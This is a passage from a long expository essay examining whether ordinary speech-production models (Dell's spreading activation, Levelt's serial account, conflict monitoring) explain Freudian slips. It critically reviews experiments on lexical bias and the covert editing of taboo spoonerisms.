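Repeating the experiment exactly would be awkward today, because it would mean lying to students about electric shocks and asking an assistant to dress provocatively. But the activation claim can be tested without either. Experimenters could randomly assign some people to skip lunch and others to spend an hour in a cold room, then give both groups a list with equal opportunities for slips about food and slips about the cold. They would need thousands of trials, and someone to score the recordings without knowing which group each speaker was in.

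## Can the ordinary machinery of speech explain these slips?

Motley explains a Freudian slip by proposing that thinking about something prepares the related words for use. This explanation depends on how people find words. Griffin (2024) writes in *Language Production* that speakers are typically aware of the ideas they want to express but not of the steps that turn those ideas into movements. Psychologists have had to work out these steps indirectly, from errors and from how long people take to speak.

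Most researchers accept that producing a single word takes two steps, which Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim describe in *Word Production*. The speaker first finds a word for a meaning, then finds the word's sounds. Between these steps, the word is an abstract entry that has a grammatical category but no pronunciation yet.

Slips fit this division fairly well. Someone who says "dog" for "cat" has probably gone wrong at the first step, and someone who says "cap" for "cat" at the second. People with a word on the tip of their tongue seem to be stuck between the two steps. They can't produce the word's sounds, but if their language has grammatical gender, they can still retrieve its gender.

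### Dell's model

In 1986 Gary Dell published a model of these steps that produces errors as well as correct words. It is a network of units for meanings, words and sounds. Units for the features of a cat connect to the word "cat", which connects to its three sounds. The connections run both ways, so the sound *k* also activates "cat" and every other word that contains it.

Each unit has a level of activation, which changes in small steps of time. Versions of the model differ in detail, but the basic rule can take this form:

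A(j, t) = (1 − q) × A(j, t − 1) + p × Σ A(i, t − 1) + noise

Here A(j, t) is the activation of unit j at step t. The decay rate, q, is the share of activation that a unit loses at each step. The spreading rate, p, sets how much activation a unit passes to each of its neighbours. Σ is the sum of the activation of all units, i, that connect to j. The noise is a small random amount, different for every unit and step.

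To say "cat", the model starts by activating the features of a cat. Activation spreads for a fixed number of steps, reaching "cat" but also "dog" and "rat", which share some of those features. "Mat" becomes slightly active too, because "cat" activates the sounds *a* and *t*, which activate every word that contains them. The model then selects the most active word of the right grammatical category. This is nearly always "cat", but noise occasionally makes another word more active.

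The selected word gets a large extra jolt of activation, which spreads in the same way. The most active sounds are then selected. An error at this step can produce nonsense, such as "cag", or a similar-sounding word.

Nobody built this model to explain worries about electric shocks, but it needs no new parts to do so.

### How a threat could produce "bad shock"

Suppose a participant sees "shad bock" after a list of word pairs in which the first word begins with *b* and the second with *sh*. He prepares both words before speaking, and *b* and *sh* compete to be the first sound of the second word. If *sh* wins, *b* takes the empty place at the start of the first word, and he says "bad shock".

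Suppose *b* starts with an activation of 1.00 because it belongs in that place, and *sh* starts with 0.80 because it is also on the screen and the list has primed it for the second word. The word "shock" starts with 0.20 because it shares sounds with what he is reading. No word supports *b*, assuming he doesn't know the word "bock" from the beer. The decay rate is 0.4 and the spreading rate is 0.2.

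After one step, *b* has decayed to 0.60. *Sh* has decayed to 0.48 but has received 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 from "shock", which brings it to 0.52. On average, *b* leads by 0.08. If noise makes this lead vary from trial to trial in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, *sh* wins on about 2.3% of trials.

A second participant is expecting a shock. The threat activates the meaning of "shock", which raises the word from 0.20 to 0.30. Everything else stays the same.

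| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "shock" at the start | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Activation of *sh* after one step | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Activation of *b* after one step | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average lead of *b* | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Chance of "bad shock" | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The threat has changed the activation of *sh* by only 0.02, but it has nearly tripled the number of slips. Errors are rare because the correct sound usually has a large lead in activation, and a small reduction in that lead lets noise overcome it much more often. The threat gives no extra activation to "fast passion", so the same participant makes sexual slips as often as before. Motley and Baars's group reported this pattern in 1979.

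The example contains no wish to say "bad shock" and no censor trying to prevent it. The participant would have slipped just as often if reading a dull article about household wiring had raised "shock" to 0.30 instead.

In this model, a preoccupation matters only when the competing sounds are already close in strength, which is why the experimenters needed their lists. Without the priming pairs, *sh* might start at 0.60 instead of 0.80. At that level, fewer than one trial in 100,000 would produce the slip, with or without the threat.

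A fuller model would have to account for "shock" exciting *sh* in general, which might also help to keep *sh* in "shad", where it belongs. The threat increases exchanges only if it helps *sh* more in the second word than in the first. That is plausible, because the second word's ending, *-ock*, also fits "shock", while the first word's ending, *-ad*, fits "bad".

With suitable numbers, a model like this can produce almost any result, so it needs testing on real errors. Schwartz, Dell and colleagues did this in 2006 with 94 people who had aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. They were testing Freud's 1891 proposal, made before he developed psychoanalysis, that the errors of people with aphasia differ from ordinary slips only in degree.

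The researchers had each patient name 175 pictures, then fitted the model to each patient by weakening its connections between meanings and words and between words and sounds. Dell and colleagues describe a patient who named 58% of the pictures correctly and produced nonsense words for 35%. The closest version of the model gave 55% and 34%. Across patients, the fitted models accounted for 94.5% of the variation in how often each kind of response occurred.

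This is a good fit for a model with only two adjustable numbers and six categories of response, though the researchers chose those numbers to match each patient. Predicting performance on a different task is harder. The model predicted that the same patient would repeat 57% of spoken words correctly, but the true figure was 74%. The prediction rose to 75% only after the researchers added a second route from heard sounds directly to spoken ones, without needing a word unit.

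### Levelt's serial account

The Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt and his colleagues argued that a theory of speaking should explain correct speech first, and that the real test could not be how a model handles "infrequent derailments of the process". Their model, WEAVER++, mainly explains how long people take to name things.

In this model, the speaker marks one concept as the goal. Activation spreads to related concepts and their words, but a word can be selected only if it is much more active than its competitors and a check confirms that it names the goal. Its sounds become active only after it is selected, and meaning plays no part in assembling them. Because of the check, the model produces no errors unless researchers add the assumption that checking sometimes fails.

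On this strict view, expecting a shock could interfere with the choice of a word but could not make *sh* more likely to be selected over another sound. The threat would have to influence slips in some other way, perhaps by affecting how the participant reads the pair or which errors he catches.

A 1998 experiment by Peterson and Savoy counts against the strictest form of this account. Participants named pictures, such as one of a couch, but on some trials a printed word appeared and they had to read it aloud instead. One such word was "soda", which sounds like "sofa", another name for a couch. When the word appeared 150 milliseconds after the picture, participants read "soda" faster if the picture was the couch than if it was unrelated. At 50 milliseconds, they did not. These participants nearly always called the picture a couch, so the sounds of "sofa" must have become active even though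 they were not going to say it.

Researchers now generally accept that some activation reaches the sounds before the speaker has settled on a word. This supports the part of the toy example in which "shock" excites *sh*. They are less certain that activation also flows back from sounds to words.

Some word substitutions suggest that the ordinary machinery of speech can explain these slips. When he was vice president, Joe Biden once called the pope the "president". The two words are related in meaning and both begin with *p*, and substitutions that are similar in both meaning and sound occur more often than chance would predict. In Dell's model, "pope" activates the sound *p*, which then gives "president" an advantage over the names of other powerful offices. Levelt's group proposed another explanation, that the monitor that checks planned speech may be less likely to detect an error that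 sounds similar to the intended word.

*Limited Interaction in Speech Production* reviews evidence from response times, slips and brain damage, and concludes that the levels influence one another but that this influence must be limited. Dell's model already has such a limit, because the jolt to the selected word is much larger than the activation left over from the first step.

### How does the monitor find an error?

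Most theories agree that speakers can catch errors before saying them, but they disagree about how. A diagram in *The Ability to Speak* (Levelt, 1995) shows the speaker's finished plan, which Levelt calls internal speech, going to the same comprehension system that handles other people's speech. The speaker then compares the planned words with the intended message. Psychologists call this the perceptual loop. It has an inner loop for checking the plan and an outer loop for checking the words spoken aloud.

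The theory is attractive partly because it needs no separate system for finding errors, as *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* points out. The shortest interrupted spoonerisms suggest that speakers can catch an error without hearing it. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, which defends the comprehension-based theory, cites further evidence from an experiment by Lackner and Tuller that drowned out speakers' voices with noise. The speakers still detected errors, and faster than without the noise, presumably because they were using the inner loop.

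This shows that people check speech internally, though not necessarily by listening. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed that the monitor measures conflict between competing responses. The choice is probably correct if one sound is far more active than the others, but an error is likely if two are almost equally active. The monitor can respond to that conflict without interpreting what the speaker was about to say.

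*Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* develops this idea in a computer model. When the model detects conflict, it increases the flow of activation, which makes the correct item more likely to be selected. It also strengthens the connections between that item and related units, which reduces competition the next time the speaker needs it.

Some of the best evidence for the conflict theory comes from people with aphasia. *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms* notes that how well they understand speech does not always match how well they detect their own errors, which is hard to explain if detecting errors depends on comprehension. Electrical recordings from the scalp are less decisive. *Detecting self-produced speech errors before and after articulation* reports a brain response to errors that peaked about 75 milliseconds after people began to speak. The paper favours a general conflict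 monitor, partly because similar responses occur when people press the wrong button. But it acknowledges that the inner loop could also explain the result if the errors were already present in inner speech.

The difference matters for Freud's theory because a censor that stops people from revealing secrets has to distinguish revealing errors from harmless ones. A monitor that processes the meaning of inner speech could do this. One that only measures conflict would need help from another system to be especially strict about embarrassing slips, because close competition between *b* and *sh* produces the same conflict whatever the resulting words mean.

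### The dispute over real words

Sound errors form real words more often than chance predicts. This tendency, called lexical bias, has become the main test of whether slips depend on feedback or on the monitor, although both can explain it.

In Dell's model, an error that forms a word reinforces itself. If the sounds *m*, *a* and *t* are becoming active when someone means to say "cat", they activate the word "mat", which activates the same three sounds again. The sounds of "cag" aren't reinforced this way because "cag" isn't a word. According to the editing account, people form both kinds of error equally often, but the monitor stops more of the nonsense ones before anyone hears them.

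Feedback should operate all the time, since the connections don't disappear when a speaker reads a different list, but a monitor can be more flexible. In a 1975 experiment by Baars, Motley and MacKay, the bias disappeared from lists of pure nonsense, which seemed important because it favored a monitor. They concluded that people ask themselves "Is this a word?" only when they expect to say at least some words, since the question would be useless otherwise.

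In 2002 Humphreys repeated the comparison but did not find an effect of context. Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen then ran two production experiments designed to avoid problems in the original method. They presented an early version of the work at a conference in *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors* and published the results in 2005 in *The lexical bias effect is modulated by context*.

In the conference version, every target pair was nonsense. Swapping the first consonants turns "pood gath" into "good path", but turns "pooth gad" into "gooth pad", which is not a pair of words. The pairs before the target, some of which primed the order *g* then *p*, were either all nonsense or a mixture of words and nonsense.

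After mixed lists, participants turned "pood gath" into "good path" more often than they made the matching nonsense slips. After lists of pure nonsense, this difference disappeared. This agreed with the 1975 result, but the two kinds of slip had not changed in the way the editing account predicts.

| | Slips that form real words | Slips that form nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | same in both kinds of list | same in both kinds of list |
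| Editing, as proposed in 1975 | same in both kinds of list | fewer in mixed lists |
| Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen's results | fewer in nonsense lists | no drop in mixed lists |

The number of real-word slips changed in the mixed lists. If the monitor had been removing nonsense, the number of nonsense slips should have fallen instead.

For the published paper, the researchers ran a separate perception experiment and concluded that misreading had not produced the effect of context. Misreading had been a plausible explanation because people may be less ready to see a real word after a list of pure nonsense, and early results in the conference version suggested that people could easily misread the targets. Participants in other experiments may still have misread "shad bock", but the finding makes misreading less convincing as a general explanation of slips produced this way.

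Hartsuiker and his colleagues proposed that feedback and monitoring work together. Feedback makes errors that form real words more likely in every list, while the monitor adjusts its standards to the situation. After a list of pure nonsense, "good path" is out of place, so the monitor stops it more often and cancels the advantage from feedback.

The proposal fits the results well, but a monitor that can adopt whichever standard the list requires could also fit several other results. Dell and colleagues, who might be expected to favour feedback, accept that monitoring causes at least some of the lexical bias. They add that the two explanations have more in common than the debate suggests. To reject a string of sounds for not being a word, the monitor must use the sounds to look for a word, so information still has to flow from sounds to words.

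Brain scans have given little evidence of the monitor rejecting nonsense. In one study, researchers scanned people's brains while they recited tongue twisters made of real words. A region of the left temporal lobe seemed more active when the likely slips were nonsense than when they were words, even if nobody slipped, but the difference was not significant after a standard statistical correction. *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* later used the same tongue twisters with a much larger group and found no difference. It suggests that the effect may be too small for the scanner to detect.

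The same two explanations could account for the 1979 shock experiment, and neither requires a hidden wish. The threat may have made people form more errors about electricity, as in the toy example. Or all groups may have formed such errors equally often, but men who were already thinking about electricity were less likely to stop themselves from saying "bad shock" because it fitted the situation.

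Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by also counting interrupted spoonerisms, such as "b… shad bock". If the threat causes more errors, both completed and interrupted slips should increase. If it only makes the monitor catch fewer errors, completed slips should increase and interrupted ones should decrease. Interrupted slips should be common enough to count, since Nooteboom and Quené recorded more of them than completed ones. The test would miss errors that people corrected before speaking.

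### Thoughts from outside the sentence

Sound exchanges use only material that the speaker meant to say. Slips that introduce other material are harder to explain with some theories of speech.

Butterworth's *Speech errors* follows Meringer and Mayer in dividing slips by the source of the interference, which may be another part of the intended sentence, another way of expressing the same thought, or a different thought altogether. "Die Milo von Venus", for "Die Venus von Milo", only rearranges what the speaker planned. "Lecson" blends "lecture" and "lesson", either of which would have done. But when Meringer asked a man how his sick horse was, the man began "Ja, das draut…" before correcting himself to "dauert" and saying that it might last another month. When Meringer asked about the odd *r*, the man explained that he had also been thinking "das ist eine traurige Geschichte" ("that is a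 sad story").

Butterworth complains that the leading theories of the 1970s were built almost entirely on slips of the first kind. One of his main examples is the linguist Victoria Fromkin's model, in which a single meaning enters at the top and passes through a series of stages, leaving no obvious place for a separate thought about the horse.

Fromkin could explain some word substitutions without assuming that a second thought had interfered. One speaker said "I really like to" before correcting it to "hate to get up in the morning". Fromkin proposed that the speaker was looking for a verb with the feature "not desiring" and mistakenly chose one marked "desiring". She allowed that either an unconscious wish or a random error could have switched the feature. The same explanation could apply to the Austrian president's "closed".

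A network like Dell's can accommodate a second thought because any number of meanings can be active at once. "Traurig" could become active along with "dauert" and contribute its *r*. To explain the slip, we need to know only that the man was thinking about both.

The other source can be something in the speaker's surroundings, unrelated to the conversation. Harley (1990), in *Environmental contamination of normal speech*, studied slips in which people accidentally say the name of an object they are looking at, a word they are reading, or part of what someone else is saying. In an invented example, a man reading "Tuesday" on a poster might say "I'll see you on Tuesday" when he means Thursday.

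These intrusions follow some of the usual patterns. An intruding word tends to replace the intended word if both belong to the same grammatical category, and is more likely to blend with it if they don't. The two words are somewhat related in meaning, but they sound less alike than the words in other types of slip. Harley suggests that the intruding material comes from a high level of processing but enters the sentence late.

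The weak influence of sound makes sense if words compete as they did in the toy example. A word that a speaker is looking at may already be so active that similar sounds add little to its chance of being spoken. The influence of meaning is harder to interpret, because people often talk about what is around them.

These slips are a useful comparison for Freud's cases. If a woman accidentally says the name of an object on her desk, nobody supposes she was repressing the thought of it. But an observer who couldn't see the desk might easily think the word came from her unconscious.

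### Goals that wait for an opportunity

All these explanations treat the unwanted word as leftover or stray activation. Birnbaum and Collins, computer scientists at Yale who studied planning, argue in *Opportunistic Planning and Freudian Slips* (1984) that this isn't enough to explain some of Freud's examples. They wanted to know what kind of mind could make slips that carry out a hidden intention.

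They accept that leftover activation can explain the German slip translated as "refilled", in which the speaker said "Vorschwein" instead of "Vorschein" (light) because of the word "Schweinereien" (filthy things). The speaker had already prepared "Schweinereien", so some of its activation could have remained.

They think the after-dinner toast is different. A man who wants to insult his chief has hundreds of more obvious ways to do it than inviting people to hiccough to his health, so he would never have planned to use "aufstossen" (hiccough). The word came up only because he was looking for "anstossen" (drink), and it was insulting only because he was proposing a toast. If he said it to insult the chief, some mental process must have detected during that search that the wrong word would be insulting.

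Birnbaum and Collins conclude that the goal of insulting the chief was itself an active agent. In their account, it monitored the planning of the sentence, inferred how the available words might help it, and took control when it found a chance. They recognise that this seems a strange way to build a mind, since the speaker had already decided not to pursue the goal.

Their defence is that people need to be able to return to goals they have set aside. Suppose someone in a forest is hungry and thirsty, and decides to look for food first because he can't look for both food and water at once. If he comes across a stream, he should still drink. On this view, a person who suppresses a goal only stops planning for it, and remains ready to act if an opportunity appears.

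This doesn't explain why the speaker would take an opportunity he would reject if he thought about it. Birnbaum and Collins answer that some opportunities don't allow time for thought. A person fighting an animal has to grab a nearby rock at once. Speakers also choose words in a fraction of a second, so a speaker may act on an unsuitable goal before he can reconsider it.

The example of the stream shows that people need some way to resume suspended goals, but it doesn't show that the goals themselves look for opportunities. *Predictive Encoding* proposes a simpler mechanism. When people set a goal aside, they store it with features of situations in which they could achieve it. Noticing one of those features later reminds them of the goal. The thirsty man associates water with his goal of drinking, so seeing the stream reminds him to drink.

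That mechanism could not explain the toast, because nobody would store "hiccough" in advance as an opportunity to insult the chief. If the slip was an insult, Birnbaum and Collins may be right that explaining it takes something more. But they openly start by accepting Freud's interpretation, and Freud only inferred the speaker's contempt. "Aufstossen" and "anstossen" differ only in their short prefixes, which is enough to explain how someone might confuse them.

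Their proposal does make a prediction that spreading activation doesn't. Suppose experimenters gave some German speakers a reason to resent their chief, then had them say "anstossen" both in a toast to him and in a sentence where "aufstossen" would insult nobody. If resentment merely activates rude or undignified words, the slip should become more common in both sentences. If the slip comes from a suppressed goal of insulting him, it should become more common only in the toast. The experiment would need a very large number of trials, because few speakers would make this mistake.

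There is some reason to doubt that such goals often succeed. Researchers who look for hidden motives in slips from tape recordings have difficulty finding them, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *What would Freud say?*

### Which of Freud's claims fit?

The activation claim fits Dell's model without changes. Harley's intrusions also support the claim, but in a form that has little to do with Freud, since a word from a poster can intrude as easily as one from a private worry. The claim fits the strict serial account less easily, because there a preoccupation can influence the choice of words but can influence sound exchanges only through reading or the monitor.

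In Dell's model, a hidden thought and one the speaker is free to mention have the same effect if they are equally active. Hiding a thought would therefore increase related slips only if the effort kept the thought more active or took attention away from the monitor. A monitor that checks the meaning of inner speech could instead stop more of the revealing slips. In Birnbaum and Collins's account, a suppressed goal can cause slips directly, but they don't show that it is more likely to do so than an ordinary unsatisfied goal.

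Birnbaum and Collins can include the repression claim because they allow unconscious goals to act in the same way as conscious ones. Dell's model can also include part of it. The rule for spreading activation doesn't depend on awareness, so a wish that the speaker doesn't know about could activate "hiccough" just as a menu activates "soup". But under this rule repression doesn't strengthen a wish, and Freud thought repression was what made the wish come out.

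## Are embarrassing slips made silently and then stopped?

Saying "bad shock" by mistake would embarrass nobody, but other slips could. After a list that primes *k* before *t*, a participant who has to say "tool kits" may say "cool tits" instead. The same exchange turns "tool carts" into "cool tarts", which is much less embarrassing.

Suppose participants say "cool tarts" more often than "cool tits", even though the lists prime both exchanges equally. They may form the taboo phrase less often. Or they may form both phrases equally often but stop the taboo one before saying it, which psychologists call covert editing. Counting slips can't distinguish these explanations, because either would result in fewer taboo slips. An experimenter needs some sign that participants formed the taboo phrase on trials when they correctly said "tool kits".

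In experiments published in 1981 and 1982, Motley, Baars and Camden looked for that sign in participants' galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity that accompanies emotional arousal. Participants made fewer taboo slips than neutral ones, but their skin responded more strongly on taboo trials, even when they made no slip. Nooteboom and Quené conclude that the taboo words were present in inner speech before the participants edited them out. Nobody had shown the participants or said anything embarrassing, so the phrase must have come from the participant.

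Some participants also seemed to stop halfway through a slip. A textbook glossary entry on the *galvanic skin response* gives the example of someone who says "cool kits" for "tool kits" while showing increased arousal. The speaker changes the first word but doesn't complete the exchange, which would have turned the second into a taboo word.

"Cool kits" by itself is weak evidence of censoring, because people also make this kind of error when there is nothing to censor. In Nooteboom and Quené's experiment, errors like "darn door" were no more common with priming than without. The evidence would be stronger if "cool kits" made up a larger share of the errors on "tool kits" than "cool carts" did on "tool carts".

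There is independent evidence that people make slips silently. Dell and Repka (1992) describe earlier work in which people recited tongue twisters mentally and reported errors similar to those they made aloud. They also quote the linguist Charles Hockett, who noticed slips in his own inner speech and often caught them before he said them. Covert editing is therefore possible, but we still need to know whether people do it more often when the slip would be taboo.

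### Brain responses to slips nobody makes

The skin responds too slowly to show when a taboo phrase came to mind. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage changes on the scalp, can track events millisecond by millisecond. Severens, Janssens and colleagues combined it with the SLIP procedure in *When the brain tames the tongue* (2011). About 600 milliseconds after the signal to speak, they found a negative voltage shift that was larger when the list could produce a taboo slip. They found no such difference when the target pair first appeared.

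Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, tested 32 German-speaking students at the University of Lübeck. Their paper illustrates the method in English with "luck finger", which can become "fuck linger", and "lame finger", which can become the harmless "fame linger". Each student had 152 chances to make a taboo slip and 152 to make a neutral one. They made taboo slips on 0.43% of the trials and neutral slips on 0.91%, a statistically significant difference.

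The researchers excluded seven students from the EEG analysis because their recordings contained too much interference. In the remaining 25, a negative voltage developed over the front of the head about half a second after the target pair appeared. It seemed larger on taboo trials, especially between 600 and 800 milliseconds. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues interpret the voltage as a sign of conflict between the correct pair and the slip, with more conflict when the slip would be taboo.

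The statistical support for this is thin. Across the six electrodes analysed, taboo and neutral trials did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.094). The size of the difference varied significantly with position on the scalp, so the researchers tested each electrode separately and found an effect at only one, in the middle of the forehead region (p = 0.03). A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The researchers also chose the 600–800 millisecond window after looking at where the two conditions differed most, which makes a chance difference easier to find.

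The timing also differed from the 2011 study: Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues found the difference only after the target pair, while Severens and her colleagues had found it only after the signal to speak. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues suggest that the effect may have come later in the 2011 study because its lists had more fillers and more pairs that nobody had to say. This is plausible, since people who rarely have to speak might wait for the signal before preparing. But this explanation allows the effect at either time, so testing it would require another experiment.

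*Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* (2024), by members of the same laboratory, used a similar task, but its 23 healthy participants showed neither of the earlier EEG effects. The researchers point out that these people were older than the students in the previous experiments, mostly men, and from a wider range of occupations, so they may have felt differently about taboo words. That could explain the difference, but the earlier effects may also have been unreliable.

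### Where does the stopping happen?

In *Functional mechanisms involved in the internal inhibition of taboo words*, Severens, Kühn and colleagues (2011) tested whether holding back a taboo word resembles stopping at an external signal or deciding for oneself not to act. They had people do the SLIP task during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate activity in different parts of the brain. They found activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region behind the right side of the forehead that other researchers had associated with stopping at a signal.

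In a typical stopping experiment, a participant prepares a response and must cancel it if a signal appears. Psychologists model this as a race between one process that produces the response and another that stops it. Severens and colleagues propose that people have learned the rule against saying taboo words so well that it acts as an internal stop signal. If the stopping process wins, the participant suppresses the taboo slip and says "tool kits" as intended.

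This explanation infers a mental process from the location of brain activity, which works only if the region does nothing else that the task might require. Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010), in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, note that experiments on stopping rarely controlled for the demands on attention, so it was unclear whether the region stops responses or detects important cues more generally. People might notice a nearly obscene phrase, so the activity could reflect detecting the phrase rather than stopping it.

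*Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* reports a taboo effect in a different part of the brain. Thirty-four people silently recited lists of four words in time with a flashing light. "Wing bib bit whip" might lead them to turn "bit" into "wit", while "shine bib bit ship" might lead them to turn it into "shit". After each list, they reported whether they had got it right. On the lists they reported as correct, an area of the left temporal lobe associated with processing words was more active when the likely slip was taboo. Of the 34 people, 24 showed this effect individually. The right inferior frontal gyrus was not among the regions where taboo and neutral lists differed.

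The paper attributes the left temporal activity to people correcting taboo errors internally. But the taboo lists contained different words from the neutral lists, often at the beginning and end, so some of the difference in activity could come from retrieving those words.

The participants' reports complicate the explanation further. They reported errors on 12.4% of the lists that could produce taboo words and 15.3% of the lists that could produce neutral words. If they had formed both kinds of slip equally often and then noticed and stopped the taboo ones, we would expect them to report about as many of each. They may have corrected some taboo slips before becoming aware of them, as the paper proposes, or made slightly fewer in the first place. They also had less reason to stop a taboo word, because nobody could hear it.

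### How strong is the difference in slips?

The two Lübeck experiments give averages per person, from which we can work out roughly how many slips there were.

| Group | People | Taboo slips | Neutral slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2020 | 32 | 21 | 44 |
| Healthy participants, 2024 | 23 | 5 | 35 |
| People with Tourette syndrome, 2024 | 19 | 11 | 29 |

Taboo slips were rarer in every group, and much rarer in two. But the numbers are small, and the slips weren't spread evenly across participants. The test result in the 2020 paper implies that only about 11 of the 32 students made more of one kind of slip than the other. That test also treats the word pairs as fixed, so it can't show whether the result would hold with different phrases. Each experiment used 38 pairs of each kind. If two or three of the neutral pairs were unusually easy to get wrong, as one pair was in Thieffry and colleagues'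 experiment, they could account for much of the gap. The second experiment does little to rule this out, because it adapted the first one's task and used very similar material.

Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues tried to make the word pairs comparable. The words on the screen were about equally common in the two conditions, and people had rated them as similarly pleasant and arousing. However, these checks covered only the words participants saw, not the ones they might say by mistake. A slip that produces a common word may be easier to make than one that produces a rare word. This doesn't always favour neutral slips. One German example in the paper contrasts *Scheiße* ("shit") with *Scheiche* ("sheikhs"), and people surely say the taboo word more often.

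The second word of each pair also matters. The experimenters mainly intended the first word to become taboo or neutral, and the exchange only sometimes turned the second into a real word too. If the neutral pairs produced two real words more often, lexical bias alone would make neutral slips more frequent.

Not every experiment has found fewer taboo slips than neutral ones. According to Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues, a 2011 EEG study by Severens and colleagues found more, with slips on about 1% of trials. The Tourette paper describes the same study as finding no spoken errors. Either way, there were too few slips to conclude much, but the results don't support the idea that people reliably stop more taboo slips than neutral ones.

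Experiments that produce more errors would help. When people must name pictures very quickly while ignoring a word printed across each one, they sometimes say the word by mistake. In one such task, they did so on 21% of trials with neutral words and only 9% with taboo words. This is much stronger evidence that people are better at keeping taboo words out of their speech, although these participants had read the words and knew to ignore them. In the SLIP procedure, the taboo word arises only if the participant produces it by accident.

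Silences could also distort the slip counts. A participant who feels "cool tits" coming may say nothing, and so may someone who has forgotten the pair. In the 2024 experiment, failing to answer was among the most common errors, but the paper reports these errors by participant group, not separately for taboo and neutral trials. If people fell silent more often on taboo trials, some of the missing slips would be among those silences. That would still support the idea that people were holding something back, but they would be doing it by giving up on the answer, a cruder method than removing the error and saying the right words.

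Participants may also have become more careful. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues acknowledge that the students might have realised after a while that the experiment was designed to make them swear. The researchers worried that this could make the words less taboo, but it could equally have made the students wary whenever a risky pair appeared. That caution would reduce taboo slips even if nobody formed one and then caught it.

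### What happened in people with Tourette syndrome?

People with Tourette syndrome have tics, which are repeated movements or sounds that they find hard to suppress. Some have coprolalia, in which the tics include obscene or otherwise inappropriate words. The 2024 study estimates that this affects about 20–30% of patients at specialist centres. The researchers expected people with Tourette syndrome, with or without coprolalia, to be worse at stopping taboo slips.

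The 19 patients averaged 0.58 taboo slips each, compared with 0.22 in the healthy group, while both groups averaged about 1.5 neutral slips. Weaker editing should produce this pattern, but the difference in taboo slips was not significant (p = 0.22). The totals were only 11 and 5, so one or two people could have produced the difference. This was also not a good test of coprolalia, because only three of the patients analyzed had it.

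Both groups took longer to begin saying the correct pair when the potential slip was taboo, which fits with their having to stop the slip first. But they also answered faster after more priming pairs, and the researchers admit that this seems odd if each additional pair strengthens the slip and makes it harder to stop. A simpler explanation may be that the signal to speak always came after one to four priming pairs, so the longer a list had lasted, the more certain participants could be that they were about to speak.

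The patients' EEG differed between taboo and neutral trials 250–400 milliseconds after the signal, and the difference changed with the number of priming pairs. The researchers think the patients were recruiting more control to suppress the taboo words. That would explain why the patients did not make significantly more taboo slips, but the theory could accommodate either result, because extra slips could be explained as a failure of control. An independent measure of each patient's ability to stop a response would make the idea easier to test.

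### A silent slip or a misreading?

The case for covert editing depends mainly on the body's reaction, but a participant could react to a taboo phrase without preparing to say it. In "luck finger", the word "luck" is one letter away from an obscenity. Someone who has just read several pairs beginning with *f* may briefly misread it, notice the mistake, and react to the word they thought they saw.

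Reading a taboo word is enough to change brain activity. In *EEG Based Decoding of the Perception and Regulation of Taboo Words* (2026), 40 Italian speakers looked at 240 neutral, negative and taboo words. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists demonstrate that AI can predict if you are reading a taboo word*, reports that taboo words produced distinctive patterns that remained detectable even when people tried to control their emotional response. The participants saw the taboo words in full, so the results don't show that a near miss like "luck" has the same effect, but they do show that EEG can differ without a speech error.

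Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues argue that differences between the words are unlikely to explain their result, because the EEG no longer differed after the signal to speak. This argument seems backwards. An effect of reading should appear soon after the words do, and they found the difference between 600 and 800 milliseconds, while the pair was still on the screen. The student didn't yet know whether they would have to say it, so although they could already have been preparing to speak, they were certainly reading.

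Slower speech is ambiguous for a similar reason. Taboo words may slow people down simply by catching their attention. Hansen, McMahon and de Zubicaray (2019), in *The neurobiology of taboo language processing*, found that people took longer to name a picture when a taboo word accompanied it. Activity also increased in brain regions including the anterior cingulate cortex, which Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues consider the likely source of the voltage change they recorded.

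Attention explains the picture-naming errors less convincingly. If taboo words only distracted people, we would expect people to say them by mistake more often, not less. Slower speech and fewer taboo errors together are better evidence for editing than either result alone.

Experimenters could separate reading from speaking by showing "tool kits" after a list that doesn't prime the exchange. If the skin response were just as strong, the phrase's resemblance to a taboo one would be enough to explain it. If the response occurred only after priming, they would still have to rule out primed misreading, which they could do by showing the same lists to people who knew they would never have to speak. The 2011 EEG study included a condition that wasn't meant to produce slips, and the Tourette paper lists the lack of one as a limitation.

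Researchers could also give participants a second task to do at the same time. The Tourette paper cites an experiment by Hamm, Junglas and Bredenkamp in which a second mental task made spoonerisms more frequent. If editing keeps taboo slips rare, distracting people should increase taboo slips by a larger proportion than neutral ones.

Covert editing is still the best single explanation for the combination of fewer taboo slips, slower answers and bodily arousal, but it is less clear how much of each result it explains. People may also have fairly limited control over their speech. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* points out that they correct about the same proportion of errors in experiments as in ordinary conversation, although one might expect them to be more careful in front of an experimenter.

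### What kind of censor is this?

Freud would have recognised a process that stops people from saying improper words aloud. He described two kinds of censorship. The first, which he called repression, keeps a thought unconscious. A thought that passes it becomes *preconscious*, meaning that the person could become aware of it, but it may face a second check before they do. Thieffry and colleagues propose that people edit out taboo slips at this second check. They compare this editing with an occasion when Freud kept a topic to himself because he didn't want to discuss it with a stranger.

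On this reading, the experiments don't support the repression claim, since the participant is holding back a word they know and could say. The comparison with Freud's conversation also goes further than the evidence, because Freud decided not to mention a thought of his own. The participant who almost says "cool tits" got the phrase from "tool kits" and a list that primed *k* before *t*. Any arousal shows that the phrase affected them, but not that they had been thinking about breasts.

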